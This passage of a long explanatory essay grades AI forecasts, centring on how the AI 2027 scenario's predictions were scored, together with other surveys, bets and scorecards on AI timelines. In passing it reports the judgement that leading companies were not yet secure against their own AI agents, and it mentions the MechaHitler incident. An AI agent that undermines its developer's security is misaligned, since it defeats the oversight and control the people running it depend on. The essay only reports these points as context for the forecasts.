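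Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu had earlier offered a bet, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, against the claim that AI had a more than 30% chance of becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Two people took the bet. By November 2022 Barnett expected to lose and had published an account of how his views had changed. He conceded in March 2023, and Besiroglu did so that December. Four months after conceding, Barnett made his bet with Caplan that AI would cause explosive growth.

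Besiroglu also switched sides on at least one question. In 2025 he bet Litt that within five years AI would write number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, for at most $100,000 each. The odds were 3 to 1 in Besiroglu's favour, so he needed a 25% chance of winning to break even. Since the August result on the Riemann hypothesis was a substantial advance in number theory, he looks well placed to win with more than three years left, provided the costs are low enough.

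### What a price adds to a sign

Narayanan's sign about a personal assistant left him to decide whether the assistant was good enough. Basch's bet names an outsider to judge the superhuman coder, sets a deadline and makes the loser pay. The growth bet leaves even less to judgement because it relies on a published statistic, GDP. But GDP might miss much of what the two groups disagree about, including whether AI is doing most of the research inside one company.

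Bets are also weaker evidence of confidence than they seem. Kokotajlo bet partly to prove his seriousness and turned down a larger bet partly because of when it would pay out, so neither choice reflects only his confidence. A well-paid professional can easily afford to lose $100. The $200,000 that Ho has at risk is stronger evidence, but how strong depends on how rich he is.

Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil once made an agreement that involved no money but, unlike a bet, included a promise to revise their views. Kokotajlo expected that within four years AI assistants would replace the engineers he needed to build his experiments, while Erdil thought it would probably take more than 15 years. If it happened within four years, Erdil would move towards Kokotajlo's view, and if it didn't, Kokotajlo would move towards Erdil's, though they did not say how far.

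## How AI 2027's predictions were graded

Jan Kulveit's bet on the accuracy of AI 2027 runs until April 2028, but the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, has already published its own grades. In February 2026 it compared 15 numerical predictions with what had happened and estimated that the world was moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. One of the authors confirmed in the project's comments that these grades used data up to the end of 2025. The project graded the scenario again in August 2026 and raised its estimate to 70–90%.

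### Calculating the pace

The AI Futures Project gives each quantity its own pace multiplier, which amounts to:

pace = time the scenario took to reach a level ÷ time the world took to reach it

Valuation is a simple example. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out, and the scenario predicted that the leading company would reach $500 billion in June 2025, about two and a half months later. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months. Dividing 2.5 by 6 gives roughly 0.42x the predicted pace, close to the 44% that Lifland later quoted as the project's grade.

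When a predicted level hasn't been reached yet, a grader can estimate the pace of progress by finding when the scenario passed the level actually reached. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software bugs, was 72% when the scenario began. AI 2027 predicted 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The score had risen 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13, so on a straight-line path, progress was about 0.19 times as fast as predicted. A straight line is a crude assumption for a percentage, since the last bugs in a benchmark tend to be the hardest.

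The project then averages the multipliers and divides the scenario's schedule by the result, 0.65. In the scenario, the takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence runs through 2027. It starts 21 months after the scenario's publication in April 2025, which becomes about 32 months, or December 2027. It ends 33 months after publication, which becomes about 51 months, or June 2029. If the takeoff instead starts with the superhuman coder's arrival in March 2027, 23 months after publication, the adjusted start is March 2028.

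Stretching the whole schedule evenly assumes that events will keep lagging behind the predictions by the same proportion. The project doubted this because it expected companies' training compute and human research staff to grow more slowly in later years. It therefore set its newer forecasting model to reproduce the stretched dates without this slowdown, then added the slowdown, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips, and including it would shorten the takeoff.

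### The February 2026 grades

| Quantity | In the scenario | In reality | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Well behind |
| 80% time horizon | Two different curves | METR's measurements | 1.04x or 0.66x |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion at the end of 2025 | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | 0.44x |
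| AI research uplift | Rising through 2025 | At year-end, about where the authors had first put April 2025 | 0.17x |
| Computing power | Continued growth | As predicted, except perhaps for the largest training run | Mostly on pace |

The time horizon has two grades because the graph on the scenario's website was faulty. Against that graph, progress ran at 0.66x. Against a typical path from the April 2025 model, among those that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027, it ran at 1.04x. The higher figure is the better test of whether the authors' reasoning held up, but the lower one is the better grade for what they told the public, since the website showed the faulty curve for eight months.

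AI 2027 clearly overestimated progress on SWE-bench. Even at the end of 2025, the best score was 81%, below its prediction for the middle of the year. The project guessed that no company had used much more computing power in a training run than OpenAI used for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. It had very little confidence in that guess because companies now reveal so little about their training.

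The project also judged most of the scenario's narrative to be on schedule. ChatGPT agent, launched in July 2025 with an animation of it booking a trip, struggled to find users, as the scenario had predicted for personal assistants. Coding agents worked with growing independence, though people didn't often instruct them through Slack or Teams as they do in the scenario. Some passages could hardly have failed, such as the description of how companies train a model to follow a written set of rules, which the project admitted was already true when it published the scenario.

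Other qualitative grades look generous. The AI Futures Project graded its biological weapons prediction "on track" because OpenAI and Anthropic had both moved to higher risk levels for their models. A reader objected in the comments that Anthropic had said only that it couldn't rule out needing the higher level, and that the underlying studies mostly tested help for novices. The scenario also predicted that 2025 would bring no incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, except ones that users provoked. The MechaHitler episode was arguably as extreme, but the project left the question open because users had partly prompted it.

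Another reader pointed out a miss that the post had left out. In the story, the leading company seems to keep its best model to itself for months, but by early 2026 customers were apparently getting new coding models only about a month after the companies' own staff. One of the authors agreed and said the omission was an oversight. This miss is more important than the one on SWE-bench, because much of the danger in AI 2027 comes from one company's growing secret lead.

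### Which average to use

The headline figure of 65% comes from grouping the predictions into categories, such as compute or revenue and valuation, and averaging across the categories. Different versions of that calculation gave 58–66%. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. If those seven averaged 100%, the other eight must have averaged about 53% for the mean to be 75%.

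The AI Futures Project preferred categories because it is mostly uncertain about how capable an AI can be with a given amount of computing power, and it can track capability directly. That is a good reason, and the choice made progress look slower, which doesn't favor the short timelines the project's members are known for. But the project announced the weights together with the results, and the grading would have been more convincing if it had fixed them in April 2025.

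The choice has a large effect on the stretched dates:

| Pace | Source of the figure | Takeoff begins | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58x | Lowest category average | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 0.65x | Headline figure | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 0.75x | Mean of 15 predictions | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 0.84x | Median of 15 predictions | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The same data therefore supports starting dates 11 months apart.

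### Newman's objection about uplift

In Second Thoughts in the spring of 2026, Steve Newman focused on uplift, which he considered the most important part of the forecast. He wrote that, by the authors' estimate, uplift was only 17% of what they had predicted. He thought the headline 65% mostly reflected things with little direct connection to real-world ability, such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction.

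Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments that he had misread the 17%. They wrote AI 2027 before METR published its finding that AI tools slowed experienced developers down, and they assumed AI was already helping more than it was. They later lowered their estimate for April 2025 but still graded progress against the original one. Kokotajlo said the slope of the line was similar to what they had expected, but the whole line had shifted down.

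An invented example shows how this produces such a low grade. Suppose the scenario has uplift starting at 1.20x in April 2025 and gaining 0.02 a month, while actual uplift starts at 1.05x and gains the same 0.02 a month. After nine months, actual uplift is 1.23x. The scenario reached that level after a month and a half, so the grade is 1.5 ÷ 9, or 0.17x, even though both are rising equally fast. The replies were hard to follow on this point because Lifland described the pace as "17% slower", which would be a grade of 0.83x.

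Newman thanked them and corrected his article. They were right about the arithmetic, but part of his objection still holds. In the invented example, the world stays seven and a half months behind, which is a real delay in the quantity that drives the scenario. Lifland also acknowledged that nobody can observe uplift directly and that the project's figure was an educated guess. So the headline average rested mainly on things people could measure, while the most important quantity, uplift, was the hardest to measure.

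Newman had put revenue at 80% of the prediction, but Lifland explained that this figure averaged revenue with valuation. If the average included one grade for each, revenue must have scored about 1.16x, since valuation scored 0.44x. Kokotajlo considered revenue "pretty directly related to real-world AI capabilities" and pointed out that it had pulled further ahead since February.

Newman originally wrote that the two accounts of AI's future don't diverge in their predictions until strong AGI arrives. Lifland disagreed, saying that plenty of evidence would favor one account or the other before then, though he worried that people would fail to update on it because none of it would be conclusive. Newman then changed his sentence to say that the predictions don't diverge "much".

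### The August 2026 regrade

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the pace at 70–90%, depending on which measures are included and how they are combined. The set of predictions had changed since the earlier figure of 65%, so the rise doesn't by itself show that AI had sped up. The AI Futures Project dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which had gone badly, and the late-2025 compute predictions, which had mostly gone well. It also left out the prediction about the largest Chinese company's computing budget, for lack of data.

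A fixed delay would also make the multiplier rise over time. If the world were always three months behind the scenario, its pace would be 6 ÷ 9, or 67%, at the end of 2025 and 13 ÷ 16, or 81%, at the end of July 2026. Both figures fit the published grades. But a fixed three-month delay puts the start of the takeoff in April 2027, while a constant 67% pace puts it in November 2027.

Uplift still scored far below the other measures, partly because of the same revised starting point. The project now estimated uplift separately for the AI that companies sell and the AI they use internally, but had poor evidence for both. METR's newer study of developers found that AI made them 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff, surveyed in April 2026, estimated their own coding speed-up at 4x on average.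 Neither figure is directly comparable with the scenario's 1.9x for the end of 2026, which covers AI research as a whole. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) were using a new METR estimate to put AI's acceleration of research five months ahead of the scenario (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

The project thought the story's account of early 2026, which centres on automated coding, was very accurate. It found the account of mid-2026 less accurate. As far as it could tell, China had not merged its AI companies' work or made acquiring computing power an overriding priority. But the scenario had put Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, close to the gap of about seven months found in an analysis the project cited. The project also still considered the scenario's 12% a reasonable estimate of China's share of computing power.

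In the scenario, the leading company reaches security level 3, which means it is protected against criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders. The project did not give Anthropic or OpenAI that rating because it judged that neither was yet secure against its own AI agents. The security levels date from before anyone had to worry about such agents, and the project acknowledged that the companies might do better if it considered only model theft.

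The largest error concerned public attention. The survey the project had chosen as its measure showed no increase in how much AI was on people's minds. The authors felt that AI was much more prominent than a year earlier and wondered whether they had picked a bad measure. They may have, but people who work on AI are poorly placed to judge how much everyone else thinks about it, and forecasters choose a measure in advance so that such impressions don't decide the grade. A better argument for leaving this prediction out of the average is that public inattention doesn't slow AI research, so a low score here is weak evidence about when coding will be automated.

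### Gradings by other people

In an early check in autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that every prediction for August had essentially come true by the end of September, about a month late. The scenario was then only six months old, so events had covered five months of the story in six, a pace of about 0.83x. The check overstated progress on SWE-bench, where AI hadn't reached the predicted score even by December.

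The most systematic outside effort is *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), by someone in Hamburg who helps organisations adopt AI and has no connection with the project. It breaks the scenario into 53 predictions, each with its own page of evidence for and against. AI agents gather the evidence every week, and the author approves every change of status. The count in April 2026 was:

| Status | Predictions |
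|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The first three rows account for 27 of the 53 predictions, or 51%. Excluding the 22 that are still emerging or untestable raises the share to 27 of 31, or 87%. The author found the result broadly in line with the project's 65%, but the tracker measures a share of claims while the project's figure measures speed. Every claim in a scenario could come true at half the predicted pace. The tracker also uses the project's grades as a reference point, so agreement between the two is weak confirmation.

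The tracker's author noticed that most of the capability predictions were running late, while those about safety, security and government were coming true on time or early. The main example of an early one is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026. It found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in widely used software, though Anthropic had not trained it specifically for hacking. The author matches it to Agent-2, the second-generation AI that the scenario places in early 2027, and so rates it about a year early.

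FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) matches the same event to a different sentence, in the story's section on late 2025, where the training that teaches Agent-1 to code also makes it "a good hacker". Mythos was a few months late by that reading. Both matches are reasonable, because the story describes hacking ability more than once and graders are free to choose which description to use.

FutureSearch is a forecasting company whose staff were the most cautious contributors to the original timelines forecast. It admits in its review that a story is hard to score for accuracy, and some of the parallels it draws are loose. In AI 2027, the leading company sidelines employees who sympathise with AI safety in May 2027. FutureSearch compares this with the US Defense Secretary's decision in February 2026, later blocked by a federal judge, to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company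 refused to drop certain limits on the use of its models. Both involve treating concern about safety as disloyalty, but in the real case a government was punishing a company, not a company purging its own staff. FutureSearch also likened Anthropic's restriction of Mythos to about 40 organisations to the story's secret model, although Anthropic had announced Mythos and published its evaluation. Like the project, FutureSearch saw little sign of the role that the story gives to China.

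In March 2026, a reader of the February grades asked ChatGPT for its own grade and posted the answer, 70% with a range of 60–80%, in the AI Futures Project's comments. ChatGPT reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 75% on a version of OSWorld, the test of basic computer tasks, where the scenario had predicted 80% for early 2026. But ChatGPT had started from the project's figure of 65% and adjusted upwards, so its grade adds little to the project's own assessment.

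The harshest grade came in November from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which compared the scenario's 80% time horizons with the lengths of tasks that AI was completing inside OpenAI and Google. The scenario's horizons were 111 and 114 times as long. Estimates extrapolated from METR's tests were also too long, by factors of 33 and 41.

Naam's figures don't contradict the project's 1.04x, because they come from the messy work that AI companies do, while METR tests AI on self-contained tasks with clear instructions, and the scenario's horizons extend METR's trend. His ratios also depend on which of the scenario's curves one uses, since the project's two figures for December 2026 differ by a factor of about 17. But most of the difference between METR's tests and the companies' own work would remain with any curve. Narayanan and Kapoor have said all along that benchmarks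 overstate usefulness, and this difference is the best evidence for their view in any of the gradings. AI could reach the scenario's predicted horizon on METR's tests and still be unable to do the work that AI with that horizon does in the scenario.

### Revenue and valuation in 2026

AI 2027 predicted that the leading company's annualised revenue would reach $55 billion by the end of 2026. In the spring, Newman put OpenAI and Anthropic at about $60 billion combined. By July, according to Todd, their combined figure had reached $100 billion, so the larger of the two had at least $50 billion. If the scenario's revenue grows smoothly from $18 billion to $55 billion over the year, it passes $50 billion in late November, about 20 months after publication. A real company reached that level within 16 months of publication, at least 1.25 times as fast as the scenario predicted.

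Kokotajlo had committed to treating revenue growth of twofold or less in 2026 as a sign of longer timelines. With five months of the year left, the leading company's annualised revenue had already grown at least 2.5-fold. Newman didn't accept revenue as strong evidence. He agreed that it was extraordinarily high for such a young technology, but thought it low for AI as capable as the benchmark scores imply, as one would expect if businesses were finding AI hard to integrate.

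Valuation caught up later. Lifland, commenting in Second Thoughts, gave the scenario's figures as $1 trillion for April 2026 and $3 trillion for December, although the project's February post had said $2.5 trillion for 2026. OpenAI's official valuation that spring was $852 billion, but private trades in OpenAI and Anthropic shares implied a little over $1 trillion for each company, so Lifland judged valuation to be about on trend. Anthropic went public in November, and the Associated Press reported that the first day's closing price, 17% above the offer price, valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. According to Fortune, the shares were about 45% above the offer price by 4 December, which implies a valuation of about $2.2 trillion. Assuming smooth growth from $1 trillion in April, that is one or two months behind the scenario, or 0.9 to 0.95 times its pace, depending on whether the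 December figure is $3 trillion or $2.5 trillion.

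## How other dated AI forecasts scored

AI 2027 overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified and public attention, and slightly underestimated revenue. We can judge whether these errors were unusual by comparing them with other people's forecasts. A few months before the scenario came out, AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, asked 421 people several similar questions.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

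*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the survey, which ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Dean and Lifland, two of the survey's three creators, co-wrote *AI 2027*. During the survey, OpenAI announced o3, which scored much higher than its predecessors, and later respondents generally expected faster progress than earlier ones.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Among respondents, 73% had professional or academic experience in AI, and four fifths of that group had five years or less. Half of respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human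 extinction. Their outlook was much closer to that of AI 2027 than to that of Narayanan and Kapoor.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting level | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 is a human expert's reference solution) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, or 72% after o3 | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 41% |
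| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

AI 2027's mistake on SWE-bench was therefore common among people with similar views. Some respondents reasoned that companies train their models to do well on SWE-bench specifically, and that scores tend to rise quickly once they start rising. AI 2027 came much closer than the survey on revenue, but it had a few more months of data and forecast revenue for one company instead of three.

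The survey's revenue error came partly from an outdated starting figure. The figure AI Digest gave respondents relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, and by December the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would multiply by 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure and removed roughly two fifths of the error. The rest came from almost fivefold growth in a year, which few people expected. Respondents could also give ranges that they were 80% sure contained the answer. The ranges contained it 87% of the time on SWE-bench but only 58% of the time on revenue.

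Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored slightly worse than those who expected them later, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect rapid benchmark progress and still have long timelines if they think benchmarks are a poor guide to how close AI is to replacing people. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Lifland wrote that the accurate benchmark forecasts would "naively" suggest that human-level machines were on track for 2030. But if people with later dates forecast the benchmarks equally well, the results are no reason to prefer 2030.

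Lifland chose the scoring method and decided how each question had turned out, so he kept his own forecasts anonymous. His colleagues Larsen and Kokotajlo came 16th and 41st out of 413. Most of the answers were published numbers, which left him little room to favour anyone, but a few required judgement. One question was whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues wrote that they would mark the question ambiguous because OpenAI had replaced the rating system. The final answer was yes, so the median forecast of 30% was an underestimate. The RE-Bench result also covered only five of the seven tasks in the question, and the makers of OSWorld changed most of its tasks during the year.

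Five of the survey's 11 questions were about benchmarks, and four were about OpenAI's ratings of its own models. Only the other two, on revenue and public concern, measured anything in the wider world, and the median forecast was far off on both. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had less good data to extrapolate from for such questions. If so, the same people would probably have scored worse on a survey with more questions about adoption or jobs.

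### Todd's scoring of 18 months

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, concluded in October 2026 that almost everyone had underestimated AI. He thought superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most and AI experts less so, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Readers would have done well to assume that anything those leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

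Todd started with his own predictions. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030 and sketched what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if trends continued. He later judged about three of those informal predictions to be on track and three or four to be too slow. In August 2025 he joined and began making formal forecasts for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public.

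| Measure | Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 6 hours | On track, and past 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Leading AI companies' annualised revenue | $225 billion | Perhaps too high |

A fifth forecast, that AI would assist with 12% of work tasks by 2027, could also still come true. The figure was 5.7% at the end of 2025, higher than the 4% most forecasters had expected.

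Most of the panel did worse than Todd on the benchmarks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected AI to score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the benchmark's problems soon after the survey closed. The problems change over time, which may explain why Todd's figure for the same period is higher.

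The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an important open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. An OpenAI system solved the one on the equations of fluid flow in September 2026, 28 years early. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, with one of the few correct predictions, which Gary Marcus had called "pure fantasy".

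Todd blames two mistakes for his low forecasts. First, AI progress had sped up in 2024, but he often assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, he misread small percentage gains. Early in a benchmark's life, a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a model that has only reached 4% may be much closer to a high score than it looks.

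Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed that by July. Even AI 2027 was too low, forecasting $38 billion for the leading company in September 2026, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was around $65 billion. Todd considers AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts overall. He and most other forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have had large effects on GDP or employment, which Narayanan and Kapoor would have expected.

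Todd scored his forecasts before their deadline, which favours his conclusion that "almost everyone underestimated it". A forecast for December 2026 can be proved too low in October if events have already passed it, but it can't be proved too high until the deadline. His revenue forecast of $225 billion was therefore still open when his FrontierMath forecast had already failed. Todd graded himself, but the panel's organisers had written the questions, so it was harder for him to pick flattering ones. Four of his five formal forecasts concerned benchmarks or revenue, so his conclusion is well supported for those measures and much less so for AI's effects on daily life.

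His ranking of superforecasters below experts is also uncertain. *Assessing near term accuracy in the existential risk persuasion tournament* covers 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, not all of them about AI. Overall, superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well, and both groups underestimated AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the organisers say they will need results from 2030 to learn how accuracy over a few years relates to accuracy over longer periods.

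### How the choice of forecasts changes the result

Collections of bold public predictions show very different results from Todd's. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the "loudest" predictions. Only one of the five it had settled by September was correct, the prediction that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three of the four misses came from company leaders. Elon Musk had expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had expected AI to write 90% of code, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had expected agents to join the workforce. Taylor, who collected predictions for 2025, also marked as false a claim that an agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement.

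The Ledger and Todd can both be right about company leaders. The Ledger counts a prediction as a miss if it hasn't come true by its deadline, while Todd's rule of thumb allows up to a year's delay. Highly publicized predictions are also more extreme than a panel's median forecast, so more of them should be expected to fail.

Sceptics can have poor records too. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu examined the forecasts of Zitron, a widely read critic of the AI industry. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that none of the large technology companies knew how to grow any more. Meta's revenue rose 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026, and revenue at Google's parent company and Microsoft also grew by double digits. Luu, a former Google engineer, discloses that he owns index funds and some start-up investments. He chose Zitron because people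 often cite him, so Zitron's record is weak evidence about more careful sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor.

Luu also shows how much a score can depend on the grader. Admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil say 86% of a set of his predictions were right, but when Luu checked the same predictions, he found that 7% were. The State of AI Report, an annual review, is more restrained in grading itself. It makes about ten predictions a year and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a hit rate of 48%. Even an honest hit rate is hard to interpret, since a forecaster can raise it by making safer predictions.

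### "Situational Awareness" after two years

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the 165-page essay "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and predicted an arms race between the US and China. The essay shares much of AI 2027's outlook but came out ten months earlier, so it allows slightly more time to check the same kind of forecast.

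Edison (2026), in *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*, graded eight of its predictions and listed evidence that would reverse some of the verdicts.

| Prediction | Verdict, June 2026 | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| AI outpaces college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026 | On track | Wrong if, at the end of 2026, leading models still need human cleanup on most entry-level tasks |
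| Computing power and better algorithms together improve AI's effective computing power about tenfold a year | On track | Wrong if the next generation falls more than tenfold below the trend, or a major company publicly gives up on scaling |
| Investment heads for a trillion dollars | On track, ahead of forecast | None given |
| Open-source models fade and secret algorithms give the US a lasting lead | Wrong | Open again if these models fall more than about 18 months behind for two generations, or if they turn out to depend on copying other models' outputs and companies find a lasting way to stop it |
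| AI does the work of an AI researcher by 2027 | Open | Wrong on 1 January 2028 if AI has not automated a "meaningful fraction" of AI research engineering |
| The US government starts an AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Open | None given |
| Intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029 | Too early | None given |
| Superintelligence and a decisive advantage in the 2030s | Too early | None given |

These conditions are closer to proper advance commitments than most of those by the AI 2027 authors or by Narayanan and Kapoor, but they cover only half of the predictions. The most important verdict depends on a "meaningful fraction" that Edison had not yet defined. He promised to define it before the deadline and asked readers for suggestions.

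Edison based his first verdict, that AI's knowledge work was "on track", mainly on benchmarks, including a score of about 83% on GDPval, a test based on professional tasks. But his condition for reversing the verdict concerns whether AI can finish ordinary jobs without someone fixing its work afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor would give much more weight to how AI does on those ordinary jobs than to the GDPval score.

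One reader disputed the only "wrong" verdict, arguing that open-source models remained well behind and that investors clearly thought the leading companies had an advantage. Edison replied that a gap of three to six months was the opposite of fading, though he accepted that the margin was not huge. The narrower claim that the very best models would stay proprietary was still true, but he thought Aschenbrenner's case for treating models as state secrets needed the broader claim.

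Verdicts on revenue forecasts can go out of date quickly. Aschenbrenner had sketched annualised AI revenue of $100 billion by mid-2026. In March, *How did Leopold do?* (Harris, 2026) put actual revenue at $60 billion on the most generous count, and in June Edison's *Situational Awareness* scorecard still rated revenue "meaningfully behind". OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in July. Neither evaluation specifies whether the target was for the whole industry, in which case Aschenbrenner was almost exactly right, or for a single company, in which case revenue fell well short.

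Claude did most of the grading in both evaluations. Harris supplied the prompts and framing, and had Google's Gemini criticise the results. Edison set the framing, checked the sources and took responsibility for the grades, but Claude gathered the evidence behind each one. Claude's developer, Anthropic, is one of the companies whose progress Aschenbrenner was forecasting, although there is no obvious reason an AI model would favour him. The two evaluations also aren't independent, because Edison drew on Harris's.

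Concrete predictions are the easiest to grade, so scorecards lean towards numbers and away from strategic claims that may matter more. Harris's first version gave little space to the arms race with China, which a commenter considered the essay's central claim, and Harris then added a section on it. Edison acknowledged the same problem.

### A sceptic's predictions for the end of 2027

Taylor Lunt, a programmer who thought AI 2027 was "way off", decided that gloating at Christmas 2027 wouldn't count unless he had published his own predictions first. Lunt (2025), in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, made about 20. By the end of 2027, he expects:

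- AI will not be meaningfully improving itself, and will not outperform most AI researchers or programmers.
- AI will not substantially speed up software projects, and he will still believe that it makes him less than 25% more productive.
- AI will still reason in readable text.
- AI will not produce important scientific breakthroughs, "except by accident".
- People will broadly acknowledge that large language models are reaching a plateau.
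- The market for AI companions will at least double.

Lunt distinguishes "shallow" thinking, such as recall and step-by-step calculation, from the "deep" thinking that makes new connections. He argues that language models are bad at deep thinking because they pass information once through a fixed number of layers to produce each word or part of a word, then start again with their working memory wiped. The claim about memory is overstated, since a model can reuse much of what it computed for earlier words. But his argument still implies that larger models of the same kind will keep failing at original work, a prediction that differs from AI 2027's.

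He also objects that the scenario's mathematics conceals guesses. For the step from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, its authors gave a 15% chance that humans alone would need no time at all, 25% that they would need two years and 60% that they would need five. The average is:

0.15 × 0 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.60 × 5 = 3.5 years

The arithmetic is sound, but Lunt found little basis beyond intuition for the percentages or the years. He calls his own predictions guesses too, and thinks the authors should have presented theirs that way.

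The prediction about breakthroughs already looks wrong in mathematics. Lunt could hardly call the full proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 an accident, or OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, though he might say that of Claude's partial result in August, which came while Claude was trying to prove the whole hypothesis. The prediction about self-improvement is also in doubt. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that the company was developing AI twice as fast as the year before, though Lunt could ask how much of the increase was due to AI.

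Other predictions would prove little even if they came true. Lunt predicts that no president will seriously discuss nationalising AI and that no Chinese spies will steal a model, but the AI 2027 authors, whose median dates were later than 2027, may not have thought these events likely by then either. He named no outside judge, and only he can report what he believes about his own productivity. He also wrote that being wrong about the timing wouldn't change what people should do about AI safety, because he expects AI to become a major problem eventually.

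## How the AI 2027 authors moved their forecasts, April 2025 to August 2026

The AI 2027 authors kept revising their dates, moving them later through 2025 and earlier in 2026. They published many of their reasons, so outsiders can see what changed their minds. Most of the forecasters Todd compared instead gave a figure and waited for the result.

### The medians

Dates for different milestones aren't comparable. A forecaster can expect fully automated coding in 2028 and AI that beats top experts at virtually everything in 2033 without contradicting themselves. The AI Futures Project treats its members' old "AGI" forecasts as forecasts of TED-AI when it charts them, and the table does the same. The TED-AI entries for April 2026 are approximate because the AI Futures Project announced only that the forecast dates had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

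| Milestone | Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Larsen | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | April 2025 | – | 2030 | – | – |
| AC | January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – | – |
| AC | April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – | – |
| AC | August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | – | January 2029 |
| TED-AI | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | 2031 | – |
| TED-AI | July or August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | – | – |
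| TED-AI | November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | 2033 | – |
| TED-AI | January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | – | – |
| TED-AI | April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | – | – |
| TED-AI | August 2026 | November 2028 | – | – | – |

Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI went from 2028 to the end of 2030 and back to 2028 within 16 months. His August 2026 date of November 2027 is for an AC, so comparing it with his April 2025 date of 2028 for TED-AI doesn't show that he now expects everything sooner.

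His August figure for TED-AI comes from a reader's question in the AI Futures Project's comments. The reader also noticed that his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) was December 2028, a month after TED-AI, although one would expect AI to master research first. The definitions allow this order because a SAR must work with only 1% of a company's computing power, but a one-month difference between two such medians means very little.

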